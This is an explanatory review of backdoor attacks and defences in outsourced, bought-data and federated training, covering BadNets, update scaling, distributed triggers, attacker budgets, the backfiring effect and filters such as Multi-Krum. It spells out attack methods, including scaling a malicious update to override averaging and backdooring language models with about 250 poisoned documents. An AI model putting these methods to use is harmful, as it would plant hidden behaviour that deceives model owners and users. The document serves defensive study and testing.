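# Backdoor defences for outsourced and collaborative training, and how they fare against several attackers

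## What outsourced and collaborative training expose to tampering

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature chosen by the attacker, such as a sticker in a photograph or an odd word in a sentence. The model works normally on every other input, so its owner can test it for weeks without noticing the backdoor. Attackers usually insert backdoors during training, most easily when the owner buys the data, pays someone else to run the training, or trains the model jointly with parties who keep their data to themselves. Any of these arrangements can let in more than one attacker. Researchers have proposed many defences, but their experiments often don't show whether a defence that stops one attacker also stops several.

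### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard example in *BadNets*. They used a traffic-sign detector and 8,612 images of American road signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Acting as a dishonest trainer, they copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the detector on the enlarged set. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. On clean images it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

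The average makes the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. A buyer who checked accuracy by class might have become suspicious, but would have needed an honestly trained model for comparison to know that 82.9% was low.

The buyer fixes the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger. The same weights must handle both the buyer's task and the trigger, which is not hard to achieve. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of the detector's late layers that fired only when the trigger was present. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, they tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage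 points.

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) credits BadNets as the first backdoor attack in deep learning. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier neural-network backdoor from 2013, but also dates the surge of attacks to 2017.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) measure how well such an attack has worked. Suppose a digit classifier has a backdoor whose target label (the output the attacker wants) is 7, and the tester has 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. Without the trigger, the model classifies 970 correctly, so its clean accuracy is 97%. To measure the ASR, the tester sets aside the 100 sevens, adds the trigger to the other 900 images and counts how many the model classifies as 7. If the count is 810, the ASR is 90%.

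Gao and colleagues define ASR over test samples in general, without excluding the sevens. By their wording, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% here, because it would correctly classify the 100 stamped sevens as sevens. Including them hardly affects how we interpret a 90% attack, but it badly distorts how we interpret a defence that claims to have reduced the ASR to 10%.

### Buying data

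Someone who trains on a purchased or downloaded dataset still controls nearly everything. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the attacker can alter only the data, while the defender can clean it, choose the model and training schedule, and filter inputs once the model is in use. The weakness is the source of large datasets. Gao and colleagues point to collections that volunteers contribute to or that programs scrape from the web. The training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, came from web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Nobody checks such material line by line, and checking would not always help. A BadNets stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who opens the file, but in a clean-label attack the label matches the picture, so a human reviewer would see nothing wrong.

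The defender in this position also does not know whether there is a backdoor to find. *Backdoor Learning* considers a defender who uses a small clean dataset to repair a suspect model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) sets a harder and probably more realistic problem, in which the defender runs the whole training process but has no samples beyond the suspect dataset and no hint that anyone has poisoned it. That defender cannot use a repair method that needs even a few hundred trusted examples.

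### Hiring a trainer

Training a large network takes a lot of rented hardware. Gu and colleagues note that two days before a big conference deadline in 2017, the price of one Amazon machine rose to its ceiling of $144 an hour. Many users therefore outsource the training. In the setup *BadNets* describes, the customer sends the provider a training set and a description of the network, and the provider returns the trained parameters. The customer then measures accuracy on a validation set that the provider has never seen, and accepts the model if the accuracy reaches an agreed figure. That figure may come from a service contract or from a simpler model the customer trained in-house.

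A dishonest provider can add poisoned samples, change the learning rate or batch size, or write parameters in by hand. The model must still have the architecture the customer asked for and pass the accuracy check. As the stop signs show, that check is weak, because a validation set of clean images contains no triggers. Gao and colleagues rate this the easiest kind of backdoor attack to carry out, with success rates usually close to 100%. They add that a provider who knows of any test the customer will run on delivery can make passing it part of the training objective.

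The customer still has the finished model and can inspect or retrain it. Someone who downloads a model is slightly worse off, since the attacker may have chosen the architecture too, and retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored detector for American traffic signs on Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The same trigger lowered an honestly trained model's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

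Li and colleagues observe that an attack that works through bought data also works when the attacker does the training or supplies the finished model, since the attacker's control grows at each step. They add that defences carry over in the opposite direction, so a check on the finished model works in all three cases. Their scheme assumes one attacker at a time, because it treats the customer's data as clean when it reaches the provider. In practice, a customer could easily send a dishonest provider data that someone else had already poisoned.

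### Federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for data that people would rather not upload, such as the photographs and messages on their phones. The participants, or clients, keep their data. In each round, a central server picks a random group of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in the parameters, called the client update. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

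The formula for combining them is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, federated averaging, which according to Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, is still the most widely used rule:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is client $k$'s model after local training, $n_k is the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ is the total across the participating clients. Averaging the updates and adding the result to the old model $w_t$ gives the same new model.

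In a simplified example, three clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 0.50. (Real models have many more; one of the digit classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370.) Clients A and B are honest, but client C is malicious, and its backdoor would work if the parameter were 1.00.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Value after local training | Update | Weighted update |
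|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.5 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | 1.00 | +0.50 | +0.10 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.12, so the new parameter is 0.62. Client C has moved the parameter toward 1.00 but is still far short of it, and if C drops out, later rounds of honest training will probably pull the parameter back. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that plain averaging also cancels most of a single backdoored contribution in real networks. To overcome this, an attacker can scale up its update. If C multiplies its update by five, the inverse of its weight, it submits 3.00 instead of 1.00 and the average becomes 1.02. Scaling works best late in training, when the honest updates roughly cancel one another, as A's and B's nearly do here.

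A malicious client controls its data, its training and what it sends. It also receives a full copy of the current model in every round it joins, which a data supplier never gets. The server's operator, who is usually the defender, cannot look at anyone's data and must rely on each client to report even its number of examples truthfully. The updates are hard to judge because one person's phone does not hold a representative sample. In the example above, honest clients A and B pulled in opposite directions, so the operator cannot tell whether C's +0.50 reflects an attack or unusual photographs. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues count such uneven client data (often called non-IID) as a security risk in its own right, since greater ordinary variation among updates makes a poisoned one harder to detect.

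Some systems give the operator even less information because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects clients' privacy by revealing only the sum of their updates. In the example, the operator would learn that the round added 0.12, but not what each client contributed.

### What "several attackers" can mean

The research literature uses the phrase for three quite different situations, and a defender who mixes them up will test for the wrong one.

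One person may control many clients. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a systematic review that includes its own experiments, gives the examples of a fleet of compromised devices and of Sybil identities, which are fake participants that one operator has registered. In the simplest case, every such client trains on the same trigger and the same target label. If the attacker controls twenty clients, the server counts each one separately, so the attacker has as much influence as twenty participants.

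Separate parties may also agree on a plan and divide the work, as when several organisations in a joint project collude. The best-known design is the distributed backdoor attack, in which each client trains on one piece of a larger trigger and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. Lian and colleagues also describe attacks in which the colluders all use one complete trigger but coordinate their updates so that each looks small while the sum stays the same, and others in which every client has its own trigger and its own target. A single controller can run any of these schemes on the clients it controls. Both situations count as collusion because all the malicious clients follow one plan.

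Independent attackers have no common plan and may not know of each other. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the example of competing companies that jointly train a recommendation model, where any one of them might plant a backdoor to push its own products. Their experiments have up to eight attackers, each with its own trigger shape and target class. The triggers are more alike than those of real rivals would probably be, since all eight are 24 pixels in size and sit in the same corner of the image.

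Several attackers can also poison the same model outside federated learning. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), several attackers contribute poisoned samples to one shared dataset, each using a random pixel pattern as its trigger. The attackers are independent, but in some runs they all have the same target label.

A defender therefore cannot reliably infer the number of attackers from the number of triggers. Gao and colleagues list several triggers in one model as an ordinary variant of a single attack, whether the triggers all lead to one label or each lead to a different one. Three triggers may come from three rivals, three colluders with assigned targets, or one attacker who wanted backups. Knowing the number of attackers would also not be enough to judge an attack's strength, which depends on the attacker budget, meaning how many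 malicious clients, updates and poisoned samples the attack uses and how much weight they carry in the average.

### Where a defence can act

The training arrangement determines what a defender can inspect. A client's update and its model carry the same information, since adding the update to the current model gives the client's model. The defender can therefore either compare the updates as lists of numbers or run each client's model to see how it behaves.

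| Point of defence | What the defender needs | Where that is available |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training examples and their labels | Bought data. A customer of a hired trainer can check what it sends, but not what the trainer adds. In federated learning only the clients hold the data. |
| Client updates | Each client's update, separately | Federated learning without secure aggregation |
| Client models | Each client's model, in a form the defender can run or open up | Federated learning without secure aggregation |
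| Finished model | The parameters, or at least the model's answers to chosen inputs | All three arrangements |
| Training computation | Control of the run, or proof of how it went | A buyer of data has control. A customer of a hired trainer needs proof, as does a server that wants to check its clients' work. |

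## Deciding how many attackers to plan for, and whether they coordinate

Many defences need the defender to set in advance how many malicious clients to expect. If the number is too low, attacks get through. If it is too high, the defence discards honest clients' work, and some defences stop working. The defender also has to guess whether the attackers will all repeat one attack or divide it among themselves, because four clients that repeat it may be more or less dangerous than four that divide it.

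### The attacker budget

Twenty malicious clients might send one poisoned update between them or a thousand, so Lian and colleagues break the attacker budget down into five quantities:

$$\mathcal{B} = (|\mathcal{M}|,\, U,\, P,\, \Omega,\, Q)$$

$|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of clients the attacker controls, $U$ is the number of malicious updates they submit, and $P$ is the number of poisoned samples behind those updates. $\Omega$ is the total weight the updates carry across all rounds. $Q$ applies only to image triggers and is the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned samples.

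In the paper's experiments, the server has 100 clients, picks 10 at random in each of 200 rounds, and gives all ten equal weight. A single malicious client can expect to take part 20 times, so $U$ is about 20 and $\Omega$ about 2. With four malicious clients, $U$ is about 80 and $\Omega$ about 8, out of a total weight of 200 for the whole run. The number of attackers, the number of malicious updates and their total weight all quadruple together, so it is hard to say which caused any change in the result.

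### Controlled clients and sampled clients

Only the clients that the server samples can affect a round. Suppose an attacker controls 20 of 100 clients and the server samples 10. On average two of the ten are malicious, so a defender might reasonably set a defence to tolerate two. But the number varies from round to round. The probability of drawing exactly $j$ malicious clients follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement:

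$$P(X = j) = \frac{\binom{20}{j}\binom{80}{10-j}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

| Malicious clients in the round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds | 9.5% | 26.8% | 31.8% | 20.9% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

The defence faces three or more attackers, which is more than it tolerates, in about 32% of rounds. The chance of avoiding this for ten rounds is about 2%.

The defender can raise the setting only up to a limit. Multi-Krum, an aggregation rule that discards the updates least like the others, can tolerate $f$ attackers only if the round has more than $2f+2$ clients. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the distributed backdoor attack, states this condition. With ten clients the highest possible setting is three, but four or more attackers appear in 11% of rounds. Having fewer malicious clients helps more. If the attacker controls 10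 of the 100 clients, more than two appear in 6% of rounds, and if it controls four, in about 0.3%.

One bad round does not necessarily implant a lasting backdoor, though an attacker that scales up its updates needs fewer of them.

Sampling also makes it harder for attackers to coordinate. If four particular clients out of 100 must take part in the same round, and the server samples ten clients per round, all four will be chosen together about once in 18,700 rounds. The attackers avoid this problem if each of them only has to take part at some point. Lian and colleagues add that attackers who adjust their updates to one another in every round need a private channel as well as synchronised participation.

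Published experiments often remove this obstacle. In the repeated-poisoning tests in *DBA*, Xie and colleagues put all the attackers into every round so that random selection would not affect the comparison. That is a sensible way to study how an attack works, but a real server would not select every attacker in every round. Most of the studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed report how many clients the attacker controls, but not how many of them took part in each round.

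### How many attackers are realistic?

In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued that researchers were assuming far too many malicious clients. They studied untargeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and aims only to make the model less accurate. Earlier studies of it usually gave the attacker 20% to 50% of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million Android devices.

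They proposed much lower ceilings. An attacker who can tamper with the data on a device, but cannot break into its software, might reach 0.1% of clients. One who breaks in and rewrites the update might reach 0.01%. For Gboard, that would still be a million and 100,000 devices.

The reason is mostly cost. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical phone costs about $25, so 100,000 would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid Android's abuse detection and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Those engineers could probably make more money stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. Someone with enough access to control 10% or more of the clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably take over the server too, and then no defence run by that server would help.

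These ceilings are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions with specialists. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The ceilings also assume that the operator has already dealt with Sybil identities. An operator who cannot check that its clients are separate devices should not use these ceilings, because a fake account costs much less than a phone.

At these low shares, even plain averaging did quite well in the experiments. On CIFAR-10, an image-classification dataset, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% rewrote their updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to client sampling, since most rounds contain no malicious client. Their simulated servers sampled 25 to 50 clients per round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of all clients malicious, a malicious client appears in about one round in 200.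 They also mention production rounds with up to 5,000 clients. At that size, a malicious client would appear in about 39% of rounds, but its share of the average would be a hundred times smaller.

These results are harder to apply to backdoors, because a backdoor only has to add a rule for inputs with a trigger, while an untargeted attack has to spoil the model's answers to ordinary inputs. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants in which eight attackers, scaling up their updates, reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor task. That is 0.01% of participants, the same as the ceiling proposed three years later for attackers who alter their updates. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 participants, or 0.5%, which is five times the corresponding ceiling. The low ceilings are therefore fairly reassuring for poisoned data, but much less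 so for altered updates.

Later backdoor research has mostly continued to assume that attackers control a large share of clients. Lian and colleagues examined fifteen papers published between 2021 and 2025 that tested the distributed backdoor attack. Among the papers that gave the number of attackers, it ranged from 1 client in 100 to 6 in 10. CollaPois, an attack from 2025, used smaller shares, between 0.1% and 1% of several thousand clients. Its attackers rewrite their updates, so the 0.01% ceiling applies, and even the smallest share tested is ten times that.

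None of this applies when a handful of organisations train a model together. In a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the clients, and all ten normally take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider rewritten updates unlikely in this setting because the members have signed contracts and employ professional IT staff. They may well be right, but their argument is only about how likely an attack is. To find out what would happen if one or two members did cheat, a defender has to run tests in which 10% and 20% of the clients are malicious.

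For models trained on collected text, it can be better to plan for a number of poisoned documents than for a percentage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size. If each document were 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them would make up about 0.004% of the smallest dataset and 0.0001% of the largest. A defender who extrapolated from the smallest dataset to the largest at a fixed poisoning rate would have overestimated the number of documents needed by a factor of about 43. The number needed was also nearly constant in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a new task.

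One person can easily write 250 documents, so anyone who trains on scraped web pages should assume that each of several independent attackers could reach the necessary number alone. The figure does not apply to federated learning, where poisoned text affects the shared model only through a client's update, and the server decides how much weight to give that update.

These planning figures all come from cost estimates, expert opinion and experiments, not from documented attacks on deployed systems. It makes sense to choose a number of attackers that fits the cost of joining the particular training run, then calculate how many will appear in a bad round as well as in an average one.

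### The distributed backdoor attack

Attackers who coordinate may be able to do something a single attacker cannot. The standard example is the distributed backdoor attack of Xie and colleagues. On handwritten digits, their trigger is four short white bars near the top left corner, and the target label is 2. Each of four malicious clients adds only one bar to its poisoned images. The finished model usually classifies a digit with all four bars as a 2.

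Xie and colleagues compared these four clients with one client that used all four bars. In one test, each of the four multiplied its update by 100 and submitted it once, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. The single attacker did the same once, in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the ASR was 89% for the four clients and 21% for the single attacker.

The experiment kept the total number of trigger pixels in the poisoned data almost the same whether the trigger was split or whole, but it didn't keep the number of attackers the same. Four attackers sent scaled updates to the model when the trigger was split, and only one did when it was whole, so we can't tell from the experiment whether splitting the trigger helped.

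Xie and colleagues tested FoolsGold, an aggregation rule that gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling one another. On the digits, the single attacker received a weight of 1.00, and the four attackers received a combined weight of 3.98. By round 30, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.91% for the single attacker and 91.55% for the four. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the four attackers' larger combined weight.

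In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker submit four times, with a quarter as many poisoned samples in each batch. The split trigger did better on loan records and digits, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. When the single attacker instead used a quarter of its dataset each time, the split backdoor lasted longer. They do not consider the four-submission comparison entirely fair either, because one client attacks four times.

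### An audit of the claim

Lian and colleagues checked whether anyone had since made the missing comparison. They searched three databases up to 5 November 2026, followed citations, and found nineteen studies of backdoors planted by cooperating clients. None compared a split trigger with the complete trigger when used by the same attackers. Twelve also did not measure the backdoor after the attackers had left and only honest clients were training, so they could not show that it lasted.

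The fifteen papers that reused the attack, eleven of them about defences, have similar gaps. Four do not say how many clients ran it. Eight do not say whether the server sampled those clients or the experimenters forced them into the rounds. None tested whether a single piece of the trigger would work alone. Lian and colleagues chose the fifteen deliberately from major security and machine-learning venues, so the counts do not describe the whole field. However, the fifteen include several of the defences that later papers most often use for comparison.

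### More attackers or a split trigger?

Lian and colleagues then ran the comparison themselves. They started with models that honest clients had already trained, gave 100 clients uneven data, and had the server sample ten per round. Within each comparison, the clients, their data and the sampling order stayed the same. In the main setting, the attack ran for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds with only honest clients. The table gives the average results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and no defence.

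| Malicious clients | What each one trains on | ASR when the attack ends | ASR after 100 honest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
| 4 | Complete trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| 4 | One bar each | 86.4% | 43.6% |
| 4 | Two bars each, overlapping | 88.4% | 56.6% |

Increasing the number of attackers from one to four raised the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 35 percentage points. Giving each of the four attackers one bar of the trigger instead of the complete trigger made almost no difference to the ASR at first, but the backdoor then faded faster. When the attackers used overlapping pieces, the backdoor lasted about as well as with the complete trigger, with half as many trigger pixels.

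Adding attackers raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every repetition, across 30 combinations of dataset, network, sampling method and time of measurement. The average increase for each combination ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 points, with the largest occurring when 14 attackers were used instead of one. In the main experiment, which compared four attackers with one, the largest average increase was 64.6 points. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, 2019) had already reported that the success of an undefended attack depends largely on the fraction of malicious clients.

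Splitting the trigger changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when attackers with the split trigger and those with the complete one had the same chance to tune their attack. Some losses were much larger when they did not. For small convolutional networks on the simpler image sets, splitting lowered the ASR by up to 56 points, and by about 63 when the bars were in the four corners of the image. Lian and colleagues had chosen the amount of local training to suit attackers with the complete trigger, and two passes over the data were often too few for an attacker with a single bar. With six passes, the closely spaced split trigger did as well as the complete one or slightly better. They did not repeat the corner test on those networks with more training, so nobody knows whether the 63-point loss would also disappear.

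Adding attackers can increase several parts of the budget at once, including poisoned samples, malicious updates and the weight of those updates. Two further comparisons help to separate them. On CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues kept four attackers but cut their poisoned samples to a quarter, and the ASR at the end of the attack fell by 6.4 points. When they cut the attackers from four to one, which reduced the updates and their weight along with the samples, the ASR fell by 35.5 points. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the two drops were 23.6 and 64.6 points. The number of poisoned samples therefore matters, but on both datasets the ASR fell much more when updates and weight were also reduced.

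They also repeated the scaled attack from *DBA* on CIFAR-10 with most of its original settings. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger kept 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker submitting once, which agrees with the original claim. But four attackers with the complete trigger kept 22.8 points more than that single attacker, and one attacker submitting four times came within 6.1 points of those four. In this setting, most of the advantage came from having four submissions, and it hardly mattered whether they came from four clients or one.

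A defender planning a test should therefore add more malicious updates before trying elaborate ways of dividing a trigger. Results were similar when 14 attackers used different combinations of bars. On CIFAR-10, the combinations added 1.0 point at the end of the attack and 9.1 after the honest rounds, whereas having 14 attackers instead of one added 48.7 and 58.2.

### Single pieces and the corners of the image

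Splitting the trigger among attackers changes what the model learns. Lian and colleagues tested every combination of the trigger's four bars and found no model that needed all four. When each attacker had used one bar, the best single bar achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's ASR across models, and in 19 of 60 models one bar alone reached an ASR of 80%. When every attacker had used the complete trigger, the median was 19%, and no single bar reached an ASR of 80%.

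Xie and colleagues had shown the opposite in one example, where the model misread a digit only when all four bars were present. They had also reported that on their loan records, where each piece of the trigger is a pair of altered values, single pieces became more effective as the poisoning continued. Given the broader set of measurements, it is unwise to treat a split trigger as indivisible. A defence that blocks the four-bar pattern might leave a single bar working, and a test using only the four-bar pattern would not detect this.

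The position of the bars also matters. They usually sit a few pixels apart in one corner, and in that layout the split trigger kept 9.6 points less ASR on CIFAR-10 after 100 honest rounds than the complete trigger with the same attackers. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the image, the split trigger kept 16.6 points more. It also did better in every repetition on a second network, on grayscale versions of the photographs, and on German traffic signs, though on the traffic signs by less than three points.

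Xie and colleagues had found the reverse. Their attack did badly with the bars in the corners, and they suggested that convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods, could not connect pieces so far apart. Their attackers each submitted one heavily scaled update, while the attackers in the newer corner tests submitted ordinary updates over 200 rounds. That difference may explain the disagreement, but Lian and colleagues did not test this, because they kept the bars together when they repeated the scaled attack. Moving the bars to the corners also changes both their distance from one another and their place in the image, and either change might be responsible.

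### Defences and repairs

Lian and colleagues tested four defences against the four attackers. Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust filter or reweight client updates, and the fourth limits the size of each update and adds random noise. On the two simpler image sets, the first three brought the ASR below 3% whether or not the attackers had split the trigger. The CIFAR-10 results varied more.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | ASR, complete trigger | ASR, one bar each |
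|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Size limit and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% |

In these runs, the three filters accepted updates from attackers who split the trigger no more often than updates from attackers who used the complete trigger. The runs therefore don't support the common claim that split triggers evade filters.

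The defended runs are less informative about the number of attackers. Lian and colleagues set Multi-Krum to tolerate two attackers, and with four malicious clients among 100, only about 0.3% of rounds include more than two, so the defence was almost never overloaded. No defended run used a single attacker or a group of 14. The large effect of adding attackers was therefore shown only for undefended training, and it does not indicate how quickly Multi-Krum or FLTrust would fail as the number of attackers grows. The defended runs also leave out the corner layout, which was the best one for the split trigger.

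Lian and colleagues did include the corner layout when they tried to repair finished CIFAR-10 models with 100 clean images. Fine-tuning on those images left the backdoor in place, as did fine-pruning, which first removes parts of the network that clean images barely activate. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, lowered the ASR to between 12% and 58% but also reduced clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. In this test, no single bar still worked as a trigger in any model where Neural Cleanse had removed the complete trigger.

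Spreading the bars across the corners made a considerable difference, however. In that layout, the split backdoor still had an ASR of 58.4% after Neural Cleanse, while the complete trigger had 35.4%. The two had been only seven points apart before the repair. A repair method that works against four bars in one corner could do much worse if the attacker spreads them out.

These experiments comprise 875 runs. Twenty failed to finish, and Lian and colleagues replaced them after correcting a fault in their code. Each configuration was run only five times, with different random seeds. Even if all five runs agree on which attack is stronger, a standard two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The large effects of adding attackers are hard to dismiss because they recur across datasets and networks. The corner results, the repairs, the repeat of the scaled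 attack and the runs with 14 attackers need more caution, because Lian and colleagues designed them after seeing the main results and label them exploratory.

All the triggers were patches of pixels in image classification, so the results may not hold for triggers made of words or of features that occur naturally in a photograph. None of the attackers adapted to the defence. Most importantly for planning against collusion, the experiments cover only attackers who coordinate by splitting a trigger between them. They do not include attackers who adjust their updates together so that each looks harmless while the sum stays the same. Lian and colleagues recommend testing filters against such attackers separately, and a defender who expects collusion should do so even if the filter has already stopped a split trigger.

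## Finding out whether independent attackers weaken or strengthen one another

In some experiments, independent attackers weaken one another. In others, their backdoors work side by side, and attackers who happen to choose the same target label even help one another, so a test against a single attacker may not show the worst case. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether each new attacker adds poisoned data or only takes a share of a fixed amount, and on whether the attackers have the same target label.

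### The backfiring effect

The main evidence for interference comes from a 2021 experiment that Datta and colleagues set up as a game. The defender contributes 40% of a shared pool of images, and the attackers contribute the other 60% in equal parts. Each attacker stamps its random pixel pattern on some of its images and changes their labels. The defender then trains a ResNet-18 classifier on the whole pool, and each attacker tries to maximise the ASR of its own trigger.

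By default, every attacker poisons 20% of the images it contributes. In the main experiment, they all target the same label, which is the digit 2 on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) and "bird" on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the attackers.

| Attackers | ASR on MNIST | ASR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 51.1–55.0% | 45.3–49.4% |
| 3 | 24.4–31.6% | 21.6–38.3% |
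| 4 | 5.0–13.3% | 11.6–14.1% |
| 5 | 5.0–13.3% | 3.3–18.3% |

Each of the five triggers had an ASR of at least 82% when its owner was the only attacker, so weak triggers don't explain the fall. With four or five attackers, the ASR was roughly 10%, which is what random guessing would achieve because both tasks have ten classes. Datta and colleagues call this the backfiring effect.

Datta and colleagues then raised the five attackers' poisoning rates. When one attacker doubled its rate to 40%, its attack success rate (ASR) on MNIST rose from 13.3% to 98.3%, while the other four stayed between 3% and 25%. On CIFAR-10, the same increase raised its ASR from 10.0% to 53.3%. But when all five poisoned at 90%, each one's ASR was about 3% on MNIST and 7% to 8% on CIFAR-10. Datta and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction and conclude that attackers cannot escape the effect by all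 poisoning more heavily.

### A shrinking share of the pool

The design makes these results hard to interpret. If $N$ attackers split 60% of the pool and each poisons a fraction $p$ of its part, each attacker's poisoned images make up this share of the whole pool:

$$\rho = \frac{0.6\,p}{N}$$

At the default rate, attackers poison 12% of the pool in total, however many there are. Two attackers poison 6% each, five poison 2.4% each, and 100 poison 0.12% each. Adding an attacker therefore reduces the share each of the others poisons, and their attack success rates might have fallen even if the newcomer had been honest.

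A run with a single attacker who poisons 2.4% of the pool while everyone else is honest would have helped to separate the two explanations. If the attacker's ASR stayed near 95%, the other attackers must have caused the fall, whereas if it dropped to about 10%, the smaller share would be enough to explain it. Datta and colleagues do not report such a run. Alex and colleagues used the opposite design, combining attacks that each kept a full poisoning rate and a separate target.

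The poisoning rate causes a second problem because it sets the size of the trigger as well as the fraction of an attacker's images that carry it. The rate determines both how much of the image the pattern extends over and how densely it fills that area, so an attacker that doubles its rate makes its trigger at least four times as large. The attacker that reached 98.3% on MNIST had poisoned 4.8% of the pool, less than the 6% that each of two attackers had poisoned when they reached only 51% to 55%. Its larger trigger may well have mattered more than its extra images. At a rate of 90%, the pattern hides most of the picture, so the run in which every attacker escalated is an odd test of a backdoor.

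Datta and colleagues suggest that the triggers dilute one another. Each attacker tries to make its pattern a strong sign of the target class, and the more patterns point to that class, the less the model relies on any one of them. But in their own comparison, attackers interfered with one another more when they chose different classes, whereas this explanation would lead us to expect less interference. Four attackers on CIFAR-10 had ASRs of 45% to 53% with the same target and 15% to 25% with different ones. For two attackers on MNIST, the ASRs were 45% to 53% with the same target and 27% to 33% with different ones.

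That comparison also shows how unstable the numbers are. Four attackers with the target "bird" and the default poisoning rate reached an ASR of only 12% to 14% in the first experiment but 45% to 53% here, although the configuration appears to be the same. The general decline appears in all of the experiments, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact ASR for a given number of attackers.

### Two defences based on the effect

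Datta and colleagues proposed two ways to use the presence of several contributors against the attackers. In the first, agent augmentation, the defender invents extra attackers. It sets aside 60% of its own images for them and gives each one a random trigger, but keeps the correct labels. In the second, agent indexing, the defender trains a separate model for each contributor, leaving out that contributor's data, and uses that model on any image the contributor later submits.

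The table shows the average ASR on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Attackers | No defence | Agent augmentation | Agent indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% (92.6%) | 7.4% (78.9%) | 4.5% (87.6%) |
| 5 | 22.3% (88.6%) | 6.5% (78.5%) | 3.7% (89.4%) |
| 100 | 9.3% (74.5%) | 3.1% (71.0%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

Agent augmentation works even against a single attacker, who has no rivals to interfere. Its invented triggers come with correct labels, so it probably works by teaching the model to ignore patterns of random pixels, which is a simpler explanation than backfiring. The real attackers' triggers came from the same random generator, so these results are little evidence of how the defence would handle a yellow sticker or an odd word. The defence also lowers clean accuracy, by nearly 14 points with one attacker.

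Agent indexing reduces accuracy less but needs much stronger assumptions. The defender has to know who contributed which data and who is submitting each image. That could work for a closed service whose only users are its contributors, but not for a traffic-sign detector, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that two contributors who share a trigger and a target would also defeat the defence, because leaving out one contributor's data still leaves the other's. They suggest guessing the contributor from how closely an image resembles each dataset, but did not test this.

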